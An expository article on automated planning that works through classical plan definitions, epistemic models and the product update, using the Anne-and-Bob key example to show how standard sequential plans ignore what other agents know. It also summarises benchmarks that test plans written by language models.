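# Standard sequential plans in automated planning, and why they fall short when agents hold different knowledge

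## Planning tasks, agents and knowledge

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal. Its basic product is the standard sequential plan, a list of actions in which each one is possible when its turn comes and which together achieve the goal. This definition comes from work on a single agent that can see everything relevant to its task. When several agents share the work and each knows different things, a list can meet the definition and still leave the agents unable to proceed.

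Engesser, Bolander and colleagues (2017) show this with an example in *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination*. Bob would like to borrow his friend Anne's apartment while she is on vacation, and Anne is happy to lend it to him. Their joint goal is for Bob to be able to get in when he arrives. Anne plans to put the key under the door mat, after which Bob will arrive, take the key and open the door with it.

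Each of these steps is physically possible when its turn comes, and after the last one the door is open. But Anne never tells Bob where the key is, so when he finds the door locked, he has no particular reason to look under the mat. Anne could have foreseen this by considering Bob's perspective. The plan needs one more step, a phone call in which Anne tells Bob where she has put the key. She does not need to give him instructions as well, because she knows he can work out the rest once he knows where the key is.

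### What a planning task contains

A planning task consists of an initial state, a set of available actions and a goal. A state describes how things stand at one moment, and the goal is a condition on the final state. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) gives the example of a father who has ordered a birthday present for his daughter. Initially, he is at home and the present is at the post office, not yet wrapped. The goal is for him to be at home with the wrapped present. He can go to the post office, go home, pick up the present and wrap it. One plan is to go to the post office, pick up the present, go home and then wrap it.

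Every action has a precondition, which must be true before an agent can perform it, and an effect, which is what the action changes. To pick up the present, the father must be in the same place as the present and must not already be holding it; afterwards he is holding it. To wrap it, he must be holding it and it must be unwrapped. An action is applicable in a state if its precondition holds there. Wrapping is not applicable in the initial state, so a list of actions that starts with wrapping fails at the first step.

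Describing actions in this way saves a great deal of writing. If the father had ten parcels to fetch, each either at the post office or at home, there would be more than a thousand possible arrangements of the parcels alone, and each further parcel would double that number. The general descriptions of going somewhere, picking something up and wrapping it would stay the same.

With several agents, the task must also specify who does what. Engesser and colleagues give every action an owner, the one agent who can carry it out. Anne owns the action of putting the key under the mat, and Bob owns the actions of taking it and opening the door. If both can open the door, the task contains two such actions, one for each agent. Single ownership does leave out joint actions, which two agents have to perform together. The agents act one at a time, and no rule fixes in advance whose turn it is.

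Ownership determines what each agent can do, and in some approaches to multi-agent planning it is the main difference between agents. *Collective Counterfactual Planning* (2026) places MA-STRIPS, a multi-agent version of the classical planning language STRIPS, among these approaches and contrasts it with epistemic planning, where agents are limited by what they know. The apartment story is an example of epistemic planning, because Bob can lift a door mat and turn a key but lacks a piece of information.

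### What it is to know something

In epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, an agent knows a statement if the statement is true in the actual situation and in every other situation the agent cannot tell apart from it. When Bob stands at the door, everything he has seen and heard fits two situations, one with a key under the mat and one without, so he does not know that the key is there. Anne put the key there herself, so only one situation fits what she knows. The more situations an agent considers possible, the less it knows. The phone call helps Bob because it rules out the situation without a key.

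Burigana and Fabiano (2026) work through a similar case with toy blocks in *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language*. Four blocks stand in three columns, and an agent watches them through a camera directly above the table, which shows only the top block of each column. The agent knows that there are four blocks and sees three. The fourth must be underneath one of them, so the agent considers three arrangements possible. The hidden block is in fact in the left column. The agent does not know this, but it knows that the block is in one of the three columns, because that is true in every arrangement it considers possible.

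The same definition covers knowledge about knowledge, since what one agent knows is itself a fact that is true in some situations and false in others. Burigana and Fabiano add two more agents, with cameras at the upper left and upper right, and assume that all three agents know where everyone's camera is. The left-hand agent can see the whole left column, so it knows where the hidden block is, and it also knows that the other two do not. The right-hand agent sees that nothing is hidden in the right column, so the block must be in the left or middle column. The left-hand agent can see the block only if it is in the left column, so the right-hand agent does not know whether the left-hand agent knows where it is.

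Anne and Bob's case is simpler. Once the key is under the mat, Anne knows that it is there, Bob does not, and Anne knows that he does not. In the model that Engesser and colleagues use, Bob also knows that Anne knows whether there is a key under the mat, but this does not help him get in. Anne could therefore have spotted the flaw in her first plan by using what she knew about Bob.

Psychologists call the capacity for such reasoning a theory of mind. *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (Bolander and Andersen, 2011) uses a well-known test for it as an example, and the test resembles the apartment story. Sally leaves the room, and while she is away Ann moves a marble from Sally's basket to a box. Children under four who have watched this conclude that Sally knows the marble is in the box. Anne's first plan rests on much the same mistake, since it works only if Bob knows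 something that only Anne is in a position to know.

A goal can also include what agents know. If the father in Bolander's example wants the present to be a surprise, the goal includes his daughter not knowing that he has it. Only the plan in which he wraps the present at the post office then achieves the goal, because his daughter is at home and would see him wrapping it there. If it didn't need to be a surprise, he could wrap it in either place.

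Knowledge in this sense is never mistaken, because the actual situation is always among those the agent considers possible. Some planning problems, however, depend on beliefs that can be mistaken. In *Planning based on dynamic epistemic logic*, Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel use an example from the computer game *Thief*, in which the player sneaks past guards. They propose a guard who sets an ambush if he believes that a thief is present and has not noticed him. The guard tries a trick if he believes that the thief has noticed him but wrongly thinks the guard is unaware of the thief. In the apartment story, Bob has no false belief about the key, but the plan fails because he does not know where it is.

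Common knowledge is the strongest kind of shared knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Common knowledge can be hard to reach. *Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2020) illustrates this with an example of two generals who win only if they attack at the same time, and who can communicate only through a messenger who may get lost. The first general sends word that he will attack at dawn. If the messenger gets through, both generals know the plan, but the first does not know that the second knows. If the messenger goes back with a confirmation, the second general does not know whether it arrived. Each successful trip adds one level of knowledge, so the generals can reach any fixed number of levels, but no finite sequence of trips produces common knowledge.

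Common knowledge comes easily in other settings. In the game that Löwe and colleagues describe, for example, when the thief and guard meet face to face, it immediately becomes common knowledge that both are there. Anne's plan requires Bob to know where the key is and Anne to know that he will know, but it does not require common knowledge.

### How planning and epistemic logic came together

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) described a program that searches for a sequence of operators, or actions, that turns a model of the initial world into one in which a given goal provably holds. According to Bolander and Andersen, the work of the 1960s and 1970s led to classical planning, which assumes that the world is finite, that the agent can observe all of it, that each action has one definite outcome and that nothing changes unless the agent changes it. They attribute the long dominance of these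 assumptions to limited computing power and a limited understanding of how to represent incomplete information and the actions of others. In 2011 they dropped the assumptions of full observability and definite outcomes by combining planning with dynamic epistemic logic, a logic of how knowledge changes when things happen, and called the result epistemic planning. Löwe and colleagues made a parallel proposal at about the same time. Engesser and colleagues presented a first version of their own work at a workshop in 2015. Their 2017 paper added a comparison between the standard sequential plan and a stricter notion, the implicitly coordinated plan, in which the agent responsible for each action knows, when acting, that the action is applicable and that the rest of the plan will succeed in the same sense. Burigana and Fabiano have since written the guideline for a shared language for stating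 epistemic planning tasks. The International Epistemic Planning Competition, the first track of its kind in a series of planning contests that goes back to 1998, adopted that language for its 2026 edition.

### What a successful test shows

To test a sequence of actions, one starts from the initial state, checks that each action is applicable and works out the resulting state before moving to the next, and finally checks whether the goal holds. In classical planning, the acting agent can observe everything, so it has all the information used in the test and has every reason to carry out the sequence if the test succeeds.

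Anne knows where the key will be, so when she checks her three-step plan, she finds that each step works and Bob ends up inside. If Bob checked the same plan using only what he knows on arrival, he couldn't be sure the second step would work, because in one of the situations he considers possible there is no key to take.

Anne's test correctly shows that Bob gets in if the two of them carry out these actions in this order. He might lift the mat on a hunch, and then the plan would work as she wrote it. But she has no grounds for expecting him to, and an agent planning for others as well as for itself needs such grounds. The conclusions a planner can draw from a successful test of a sequence about what the agents will do depend on whose information the test uses.

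## Testing an action sequence by the classical definition

Anne's first plan counts as a plan under the classical definition. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso give this definition in their 2004 textbook, *Automated Planning*, and Nau (2025) repeats it in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, lecture slides for a later textbook by the same three authors. Burigana and Fabiano start their guideline with the definition, before they introduce knowledge, and their version is the easiest to work through by hand.

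### The definition in full

A classical planning task is a triple (I, A, G), where I is the initial state, A is a finite set of actions and G is the goal. All three are described using a fixed list of basic facts, such as "block 2 is on block 1", each of which is true or false at any moment. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, so any fact not in the set is false. The goal is a formula that combines facts with "and", "or" and "not".

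An action a consists of a precondition Pre(a), which is also a formula, and a set of effects Eff(a). The action is applicable in a state S if Pre(a) is true in S. Carrying it out there leads to the state

S ∘ a = (S \ Eff⁻(a)) ∪ Eff⁺(a)

Here Eff⁻(a) contains the facts that the action makes false, and Eff⁺(a) contains the facts that it makes true. The new state is the old one with the facts in Eff⁻(a) removed, those in Eff⁺(a) added, and everything else unchanged. Burigana and Fabiano also allow an effect to depend on a condition, as when pressing a switch turns a lamp on if it was off and off if it was on. Only the effects whose condition holds in S then count. No action may make the same fact both true and false at once.

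A finite sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ is a plan for the task if it meets two conditions:

1. Every action is applicable when its turn comes: a₁ in I, a₂ in I ∘ a₁, and so on up to aₙ.
2. The goal G is true in the final state, I ∘ a₁ ∘ … ∘ aₙ.

Nau combines the two conditions into one. He writes γ(s, a) for the state that results from action a in state s, and leaves γ(s, a) undefined where a is not applicable. A sequence solves the task if applying γ step by step ends in a goal state. This single condition is enough because an inapplicable action produces no resulting state. Neither version limits the length of a plan, so a plan may include detours as long as every action in it is applicable. A shortest plan is one with the fewest actions.

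### Four blocks, state by state

In Burigana and Fabiano's example, a mechanical arm stacks four blocks, b1 to b4, on three columns, c1 to c3, one block at a time. On(b, x) means that block b sits directly on x, which is another block or a column, and clear(x) means that nothing sits on x. The only kind of action is move(b, x, y), which takes block b from x to y. Its preconditions are On(b, x), clear(b) and clear(y). The move makes On(b, y) and clear(x) true, and On(b, x) and clear(y) false.

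At the start, b2 is on b1 in the first column, b3 is alone in the second and b4 is alone in the third. The goal is to have b4 on b1 and b3 on b2. Burigana and Fabiano write the initial state as On(b1, c1), On(b2, b1), On(b3, c2) and On(b4, c3). They leave out the clear facts, presumably because a reader can see them from the arrangement.

A program that applies the definition to the letter would treat clear(b2), clear(b3) and clear(b4) as false here because the set does not contain them. Every move requires the moving block to be clear, so the program would find no applicable move and wrongly conclude that the task has no plan. The same would happen in PDDL, the standard language for classical tasks, where any fact that the initial state does not mention counts as false, as *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance, 2025) explains.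 One therefore has to add the three facts before testing anything. Block b1 and the three columns all have something on them, so they get no clear fact.

Such slips are easy to make, because most sets of facts describe no possible situation. The example has 31 basic facts and therefore more than two billion possible sets, of which only 360 correspond to real arrangements of the four blocks. According to Nau, nonsensical states do no harm as long as the initial state and the actions are right, since no plan can then reach one. For example, when a block moves, the place it left becomes clear and the place where it lands stops being clear, so if the facts about what is clear are correct at the start, they stay correct.

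With the three missing facts added, the guideline's four-move plan runs as follows.

| Action | What the precondition requires | Positions afterwards | Clear afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (initial state) | | b2 on b1 on c1; b3 on c2; b4 on c3 | b2, b3, b4 |
| move(b2, b1, b3) | b2 on b1; b2 and b3 clear | b1 on c1; b2 on b3 on c2; b4 on c3 | b1, b2, b4 |
| move(b4, c3, b1) | b4 on c3; b4 and b1 clear | b4 on b1 on c1; b2 on b3 on c2 | b2, b4, c3 |
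| move(b2, b3, c3) | b2 on b3; b2 and c3 clear | b4 on b1 on c1; b3 on c2; b2 on c3 | b2, b3, b4 |
| move(b3, c2, b2) | b3 on c2; b3 and b2 clear | b4 on b1 on c1; b3 on b2 on c3 | b3, b4, c2 |

Each action's preconditions hold in the state one row above it, and in the last row b4 is on b1 and b3 is on b2, so the sequence is a plan.

It is also a shortest plan. Blocks b2, b3 and b4 must each move at least once, so a three-move plan would move each exactly once. Block b4 cannot go first, because b2 covers b1. If b3 goes first, its one move must be onto b2, which then cannot move until b3 moves again. If b2 goes first, the only free places are on top of b3 and b4, and whichever block it lands on cannot move until b2 moves again.

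If we swap the first two moves, the sequence starts with move(b4, c3, b1). In the initial state, On(b4, c3) and clear(b4) are true, but clear(b1) is false because b2 is still on b1. The sequence fails at its first step, so we don't need to check the other three. If we instead drop the last move from the original plan, all three remaining moves are applicable, but b3 is still on c2 at the end, so the goal is false.

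### The key story as a classical task

Four physical facts are enough to encode the key story: Anne has the key, the key is under the mat, Bob has the key, and the door is open. Only the first is true at the start, and the goal is for the door to be open. The encoding assumes that Bob is at the door when his turn comes, so it has no action for his arrival.

| Action | Owner | Precondition | Becomes true | Becomes false |
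|---|---|---|---|---|
| put key | Anne | Anne has the key | the key is under the mat | Anne has the key |
| take key | Bob | the key is under the mat | Bob has the key | the key is under the mat |
| open door | Bob | Bob has the key | the door is open | nothing |
| call Bob | Anne | the key is under the mat | nothing | nothing |

The sequence (put key, take key, open door) passes. Once the key is put down, the only true fact is that it is under the mat, which is what taking it requires. Once Bob takes it, the only true fact is that he has the key, which is what opening the door requires. The last action then opens the door. Neither condition in the definition mentions who owns an action, so the result would be the same if Anne owned all of them.

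The phone call is in the last row. Engesser and colleagues model Anne's announcement in the same way, as an action that requires the key to be under the mat and changes no physical fact. The sequence (put key, call Bob, take key, open door) is also a plan. But the call has no effects, so it leaves the state unchanged, and the later actions are equally applicable without it. Deleting the call from any plan that contains it therefore gives a plan one action shorter. A planner that looks for a shortest plan will never include the call, even though it is the only step that would have helped Bob.

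One could force the call back into the plan by adding a fifth fact to the encoding, "Anne has told Bob", which the call makes true and which taking the key requires. The shortest plan would then have four actions, including the call. But this encoding misdescribes the physical world, since Bob can lift the mat whether or not anyone has phoned him. It also works only because its writer had already noticed that Bob would not know where to look, which Anne missed.

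### What the test takes for granted

Nau's assumptions for classical planning include a finite, fully observable and predictable world, one action at a time, and no explicit treatment of time. He adds that most real environments do not satisfy all of these assumptions, which he considers acceptable if the resulting errors are rare and have no severe consequences. A successful test is enough reason to go ahead with a plan only if there is one known initial state, the effects of every action are certain, and whoever carries out the plan either knows all this or simply obeys.

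If a single agent knows the initial state and what each action does, then a plan works exactly when the agent knows that it works. The agent considers only the initial state I possible, and whether a sequence meets the two conditions depends only on I, the goal and the action descriptions. So a sequence that works does so in every situation the agent considers possible, which means the agent knows it works. Conversely, if the agent knows that a sequence works, then it does work, because what is known in this sense is always true.

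A deterministic action a leads from one state S to one state S ∘ a, so the agent still has only one situation to consider after each step. As long as it remembers which actions it has performed, it can carry out the whole plan without observing anything and know at every step that the next action is applicable.

If an agent is uncertain about the initial state, it can have a plan that works without knowing that it works, even when it is the only agent. Burigana and Fabiano point out that their classical example implicitly assumes that the arm knows where every block is. When the arm has only the camera above the table, it cannot tell whether b1 is under b2, b3 or b4. The four-move plan still works, because b1 is in fact under b2, but the arm does not know that it works. If b1 were under b3, b2 would stand directly on the first column, so On(b2, b1) would be false and the first move would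 not be applicable. Even if the arm lifted b2 and put it on b3, b1 would then have two blocks on top of it and b4 could not go there.

Uncertain effects cause a different problem. If a gripper can slip, there is no single state S ∘ a for the test to carry into the next step. Nau's example is a service robot fetching an object from one room and taking it to another. The gripper may slip on the doorknob, the door may be locked, a navigation error may take the robot to the wrong room, or somebody may put another object on the robot and make the next action inapplicable. Nau also lists partial information, as when the robot does not know where the object is. Bob likewise does not know where the key is, although nothing has gone wrong in the world and every fact in Anne's model is correct.

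An executor that simply follows commands needs no knowledge. A mechanical arm that receives the four moves as commands does not need a reason to expect b1 to be clear, as long as b1 is clear when the time comes. If Bob simply followed commands too, the three-step plan would get him in. But Anne would first have to give him the list of actions, and her plan does not include that message.

### Scoring plans by running them

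Researchers still use the classical test routinely, now often on plans that language models wrote or helped write. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of 711 planning problems in 23 domains, each with a simulated environment in which a plan can run. Its evaluator applies the actions in order and records a success only if every precondition held and the final state satisfies the goal, which are the two conditions of the definition.

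The language model in their system turns an ordinary-language description of the task into a formal one, inferring the preconditions and effects itself, and a conventional planner then searches for a plan. The evaluator runs the plan in the simulated environment, whose rules the model has not seen. On 106 test problems, with plans of 2 to 557 steps, the system succeeded on 95, or 89.6%. It found no plan for two of the others, and its plans for the remaining nine failed when the evaluator ran them.

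A plan can therefore be correct for the task as the model wrote it down and still fail in the environment. In one test domain, where a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs, language models often produced plans that moved a ring while another ring was on top of it. In the blocks example, clear(b) rules out this mistake. Laule and colleagues used a second language model to check each draft plan for such errors. When they removed this check, the success rate on the ring problems fell from 93.3% to 40%.

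Running the actions one by one also shows where a plan goes wrong. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (2026) argue that checking only the outcome is not enough, because a run can reach the goal after an illegal step. They checked complete plans from four older language models, none trained for long reasoning, with VAL, a program that reports the first failing step and its unmet precondition. Among the plans that failed on solvable tasks, 89% contained an inapplicable action, while far fewer had only applicable actions but missed the goal.

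They also included tasks that have no plan. In one, the robot's grippers are neither free nor holding a ball at the start, so the robot can never pick anything up. Likewise, no block in the blocks example could move if the initial state left out which blocks are clear.

The test does not depend on what the names of facts and actions mean. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave a language model blocks problems and replaced more and more of the names for facts, which left each problem's structure, and so its plans, unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% with all of them replaced. Stronger models depend less on the names. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, checked every plan with VAL and found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved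 245 of 360 tasks, against 234 for the best conventional planner in their comparison. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names. One valid plan, from OpenAI's GPT-5, had 1,729 steps, and even a plan that long can be checked mechanically.

These benchmarks keep to the classical assumptions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues describe their tasks as deterministic, fully observable and single-agent, and name planning with several agents as a natural next step. The test for the key story has to start from a description of the situation that includes what Bob does not know.

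## Restating the definition in dynamic epistemic logic

A classical state is a set of facts about the physical world, so it cannot represent that Bob does not know where the key is. In dynamic epistemic logic, a state contains several possible situations and a record of which agents can tell them apart. Actions are extended in the same way. With these states and actions, the classical definition of a plan carries over almost unchanged.

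Engesser and colleagues show this with a shortened version of the key story. The key is already under the mat, Bob is at the door, and the goal is for Bob to have the key. The only available action is for Bob to try to take the key from under the mat. The example needs only two basic facts, m (the key is under the mat) and h (Bob has the key).

### Worlds, links and designated worlds

The model starts with a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be. The example with the key needs two worlds. In world w, the key is under the mat, so m is true. In world v, there is no key under the mat, so m is false. Bob does not have the key in either world.

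The model also contains an indistinguishability relation for each agent, which links two worlds if the agent cannot tell them apart. Bob's relation links w and v, but Anne's does not, because she put the key under the mat herself. Formally, an epistemic model is a triple M = (W, ∼, V), where W is a finite, non-empty set of worlds, ∼ assigns each agent a relation, and V assigns each basic fact the set of worlds where it is true.

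Each relation must be an equivalence relation, which means that every world has a link to itself, links run in both directions, and an agent who cannot tell w from v and cannot tell v from u also cannot tell w from u. Diagrams usually omit the links from worlds to themselves, but these links guarantee that whatever an agent knows is true. Burigana and Fabiano do not require equivalence relations, so their models can also represent false beliefs.

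So far the model does not specify which world is the real one. The modeller does this by choosing a set of designated worlds W_d, and the pair (M, W_d) is an epistemic state. In the key example only w is designated, so the state is s = (M, {w}). A state with a single designated world is a global state, because it describes the situation as an all-knowing observer sees it. A state can also have several designated worlds, for instance when it describes the situation as one agent sees it.

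### When a formula is true

A basic fact is true at a world if V assigns it to that world, and "and", "or" and "not" work as usual. The formula K_i φ, "agent i knows φ", is true at a world if φ is true at every world to which i has a link from there, including the world itself.

At w, Anne's only link leads back to w, where m is true, so K_Anne m is true. Bob's links lead to w and v. Since m is false at v, K_Bob m is false at w, and since m is true at w, K_Bob ¬m is false there too. Bob therefore does not know whether the key is under the mat. Anne knows this about him. K_Anne ¬K_Bob m is true at w because w is the only world she considers possible and Bob does not know m there.

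The formula Cφ, "it is common knowledge that φ", is true at a world if φ is true at every world reachable from it by any chain of links, regardless of which agents the links belong to. Each further link corresponds to one more level of "someone knows that someone knows". A finite model has only finitely many worlds to check, even though common knowledge involves infinitely many levels.

Bob's link leads from w to v, so m is not common knowledge in s. However, it is common knowledge that Anne knows whether the key is under the mat (K_Anne m ∨ K_Anne ¬m). This formula is true at both worlds because she knows at w that the key is there and at v that it is not.

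A formula is true in a state if it is true at all the designated worlds. With a single designated world, every formula is either true or has a true negation. With several, neither the formula nor its negation may be true. In an example from Bolander, the father does not know which of two post offices has the birthday present. From his point of view there are two designated worlds, one for each post office. "The present is at the first post office" is not true in this state, and neither is "the present is not at the first post office". "The present is at one of the two" is true, since it holds in both worlds.

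### Actions made of events

A classical action has one precondition and one set of effects. An epistemic action can contain several such pairs, called events, each of which is one way the action might turn out. An event model consists of a finite set of events, an indistinguishability relation on the events for each agent, and a precondition and postcondition for each event. The precondition can be any formula, including one about what agents know. The postcondition lists the facts the event makes true and those it makes false. A postcondition of ⊤, a formula that is always true, changes nothing.

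Engesser and colleagues call Bob's action try-take and give it two events.

| Event | Precondition | Postcondition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | m | h ∧ ¬m | The key is under the mat and Bob takes it |
| f | ¬m | ⊤ | There is no key under the mat and nothing changes |

Anne has a link between e and f because she is not there to see what happens, while Bob has none because he finds out as soon as he looks. The modeller designates events as well as worlds, and here designates both e and f, since either could be the outcome of an attempt.

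The classical action "take key" from the earlier encoding corresponds to event e alone, which can occur only if there is a key to take. Adding event f turns the action into an attempt, which Bob can make whether or not the key is there.

An action is applicable in a state if every designated world satisfies the precondition of at least one designated event. The only designated world in s is w, which satisfies the precondition of e, so try-take is applicable.

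The father's two post offices show why the condition covers every designated world. Suppose he plans to go to the first post office and pick up the present, using an action whose single event requires the present to be there. The action has an outcome in only one of his two designated worlds, so it is not applicable. Bolander replaces it with an attempt to pick up the present, which adds a second event in which the present is elsewhere and nothing changes. The attempt has an outcome in both worlds, so it is applicable.

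### The product update, pair by pair

The product update computes the state s ⊗ a that results from applying an action a to a state s. It is called a product because its first step pairs every world with every event.

1. A pair (x, y) of a world x and an event y becomes a new world if x satisfies the precondition of y. All other pairs drop out.
2. The new world (x, y) has the same facts as x, except for those that the postcondition of y changes.
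3. An agent has a link between (x, y) and (x′, y′) if the agent had a link between x and x′ and also between y and y′.
4. The new world (x, y) is designated if both x and y were designated.

In the key example there are two worlds and two events, and therefore four pairs.

| Pair | Does the world satisfy the precondition? | Facts afterwards | Designated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w, e) | Yes: e requires m, which is true at w | h true, m false | Yes |
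| (w, f) | No: f requires ¬m, and m is true at w | (drops out) | |
| (v, e) | No: e requires m, which is false at v | (drops out) | |
| (v, f) | Yes: f requires ¬m, and m is false at v | h false, m false | No, because v was not |

Two worlds remain, and neither agent has a link between them. The third rule requires an agent to have had both a link between w and v and a link between e and f. Anne had only the link between e and f, because she could tell w from v. Bob had only the link between w and v, because he could tell e from f.

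The only designated world is (w, e), where Bob has the key. No chain of links leads from there to any other world, so h is common knowledge, written s ⊗ try-take ⊨ Ch, where ⊨ means that the formula on the right is true in the state on the left. The world (v, f) is still in the model, but removing it would not change which formulas are true in the state.

Anne knows that Bob has the key, although she did not see him take it, because she knew it was under the mat and knows that he tried to take it. Bob can follow her reasoning. It was common knowledge beforehand that Anne knew whether the key was under the mat, so once he has found it there, he knows that she knew it was there.

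Suppose instead that Anne is uncertain too, because a neighbour was meant to put the key under the mat and she never heard whether he did. She then has a link between w and v, as Bob does. After the update, Bob has no link between (w, e) and (v, f), but Anne does, because she could distinguish neither the worlds nor the events. Bob knows that he has the key, but Anne knows only that Bob knows whether he has it. The formula h is still true in the new state, but Ch is not.

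### Actions that create ignorance

The state s, in which Bob does not know where the key is, can itself result from an update. Suppose there is at first a single world u, in which Anne has the key, and she then puts it under the mat while Bob is away. This action needs two events, one in which she puts the key there and one in which she keeps it. Both require her to have the key. Only the first is designated, since that is what she actually does, but Bob has a link between the two. Bolander and Andersen model the Sally-Ann test in this way, since Sally is out of the room and cannot tell whether Ann has moved the marble.

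World u satisfies the preconditions of both events, so the update turns one world into two. Bob has a link between them, because u has a link to itself and he cannot tell the events apart. In the designated world the key is under the mat, and in the other Anne still has it. Apart from the extra fact about what Anne has, the result is the state s.

The attempt to take the key cannot add worlds in this way, because the preconditions of e and f exclude each other, so each world satisfies only one of them. Actions with overlapping preconditions can make a state grow with every step. Bolander and Andersen give an example in which the state grows without limit, and prove that no procedure can decide for every multi-agent task whether a plan exists.

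All these models assume that everyone knows which events are possible. Anne cannot see whether Bob finds the key, but she knows that he is trying. In an earlier paper, Löwe and colleagues consider a case without this assumption. Two people, i and j, stand in front of a locked door that opens with one of two codes. Person i knows that the first code is correct, but j does not know which one is. Then j secretly learns the code.

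The event model for this has one event in which j learns that the first code is correct, and another in which nothing happens. When the first event takes place, i considers only the second possible. Of the four pairs of worlds and events, the update removes only the one in which the second code is correct and j learns that the first one is. In the updated state, both people know the code, but i still believes, now falsely, that j does not, so i's relation is no longer an equivalence relation. If Bob could look under the mat without Anne suspecting it, a model of the key story would need an event of this kind.

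### A formula for "possible and certain to succeed"

The product update computes what happens after an action. To state the definition of a plan as a formula, the logic also needs a way to refer to actions inside formulas. For an action a with designated events, dynamic epistemic logic has two operators:

- [a]φ is true at a world if φ is true after every designated event that can happen there.
- ⟨a⟩φ is true at a world if at least one designated event can happen there and leads to φ.

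Neither operator alone can express that an action will work. Suppose the key is not under the mat and the action is the classical "take key", which consists of event e alone. No designated event can happen, so there is no outcome in which Bob fails to get the key, and [take key]h is true. The formula [take key]¬h is also true, because there is no outcome in which he gets the key.

The operator ⟨a⟩ has the opposite weakness. Suppose that the key is under the mat but Bob may fail to pick it up. The action then has two designated events with the same precondition m. In one of them Bob gets the key, and in the other nothing changes. Both can happen at w, so the updated state has two designated worlds, and h is true in only one of them. The formula ⟨a⟩h is therefore true even though Bob may fail, while [a]h is false.

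This also solves the problem that uncertain effects caused for the classical test, which had no single state to carry into the next step. Here the update produces a single epistemic state, whose two designated worlds represent the two outcomes.

Engesser and colleagues combine the operators into one abbreviation:

((a))φ := ⟨a⟩⊤ ∧ [a]φ

The first part, ⟨a⟩⊤, is true in a state if at least one designated event can happen at each designated world, which is the definition of applicability. The second part, [a]φ, is true in a state if φ is true for every combination of a designated world and a designated event that can happen there. By the rules of the product update, these combinations are the designated worlds of s ⊗ a. This gives the following equivalence, which they number (1):

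s ⊨ ((a))φ if and only if a is applicable in s and s ⊗ a ⊨ φ

So ((a))φ means that the action a is possible and certain to lead to φ. In the example with the key, ((try-take))h is true in s, since the action is applicable there and Bob has the key in the only designated world afterwards. The formula is false when the key may slip, because h is not certain to hold afterwards. It is also false for "take key" when there is no key, because the action is not applicable.

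### The definition as a single formula

Engesser and colleagues define a planning task as Π = ⟨s₀, A, ω, γ⟩. Here s₀ is the initial epistemic state, A is a finite set of epistemic actions, ω is the owner function, which assigns to each action its owner, and γ is the goal formula. (In the classical notation of Nau's slides, γ was the function that gives the next state.)

A standard sequential plan for Π is a sequence of actions (a₁, …, aₙ) from A such that

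s₀ ⊨ ((a₁))((a₂))…((aₙ))γ

The formula, read from the outside in, means that the first action is possible and certain to lead to a state where the second action is possible and certain to lead to a state where the third is possible, and so on, until the goal is true.

This definition is equivalent to the classical one, which, with ⊗ in place of the classical update, requires each action aₖ to be applicable in s₀ ⊗ a₁ ⊗ … ⊗ aₖ₋₁ and the goal to be true in s₀ ⊗ a₁ ⊗ … ⊗ aₙ. The proof is by induction on the number of actions and works for any starting state s.

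If there are no actions, both versions require only that γ be true in s. Now suppose that they agree for all sequences of n − 1 actions and all starting states, and take a sequence of n actions. Let ψ be ((a₂))…((aₙ))γ, the formula without its first action. By equivalence (1), ((a₁))ψ is true in s exactly when a₁ is applicable in s and ψ is true in s ⊗ a₁. Since ψ contains only n − 1 actions, by assumption it is true in s ⊗ a₁ exactly when each of a₂, …, aₙ is applicable in its turn, starting from s ⊗ a₁, and γ is true at the end. Together with the applicability of a₁, these are the conditions of the step-by-step version.

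In the shortened key story, the initial state is s, the goal is h, and the only action is try-take, which Bob owns. The formula ((try-take))h is true in s, so the one-step sequence (try-take) is a standard sequential plan.

The longer version starts with the key in Anne's hands. Her putting it under the mat produces two worlds with a link for Bob. His attempt to take the key removes the link and leaves him with the key in the designated world, while Anne still has it in the other. The last action, opening the door, needs only one event, which requires Bob to have the key. This eliminates the world in which Anne still has it, and in the remaining world the door is open. Each action was applicable when its turn came, so Anne's original sequence is also a standard sequential plan here.

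A stronger goal would not change this. The update made it common knowledge that Bob has the key, so (try-take) is also a standard sequential plan for the goal Ch. Bob's lack of knowledge matters before he acts, but a goal is a condition only on the final state.

### One world and one event per action

The classical definition is the special case in which the initial state has one world and every action has one event. Bolander and Andersen prove this for a single agent, and their argument holds for any number of agents.

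An epistemic state with one designated world can represent a classical state S if the facts true in that world are those in S. Each classical action a becomes an epistemic action with one designated event, whose precondition is Pre(a) and whose postcondition makes the facts in Eff⁺(a) true and those in Eff⁻(a) false. The product update pairs the one world with the one event. If S satisfies Pre(a), this pair becomes the only new world, and its true facts are those in the classical next state, S ∘ a. Otherwise, the action is not applicable in either version. After any number of actions there is still one world, and the goal is true in the epistemic state exactly when it is true in the classical one.

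A switch that toggles a lamp has conditional effects. In the notation of Engesser and colleagues, it takes two events with opposite preconditions, although there is still only one world after each update. Burigana and Fabiano instead attach a formula to each fact, and the fact is true after the event if the formula was true before it. For the switch, the formula attached to "the lamp is on" is "the lamp is not on", so one event is enough. Bolander points out that actions in this more general notation can always be translated into the simpler one, but the translated event model may be exponentially larger.

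In a state with one world, every agent's only link leads from that world to itself. K_i φ is then true exactly when φ is true, so every agent knows every true statement, including what the others know. The classical encoding of the key story therefore amounts to a model in which Bob knows where the key is from the moment Anne puts it there.

This also explains why Anne's phone call had no effect in that encoding. The call is a public announcement, an epistemic action with a single event whose precondition is m and whose postcondition is ⊤. If a state has only one world and m is true there, the update leaves the state unchanged. In s, the update removes world v, where m is false, and leaves only w, so the location of the key becomes common knowledge.

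Even so, the standard definition does not require the call. Both (call, try-take) and (try-take) are standard sequential plans from s.

### Where the restatement comes from

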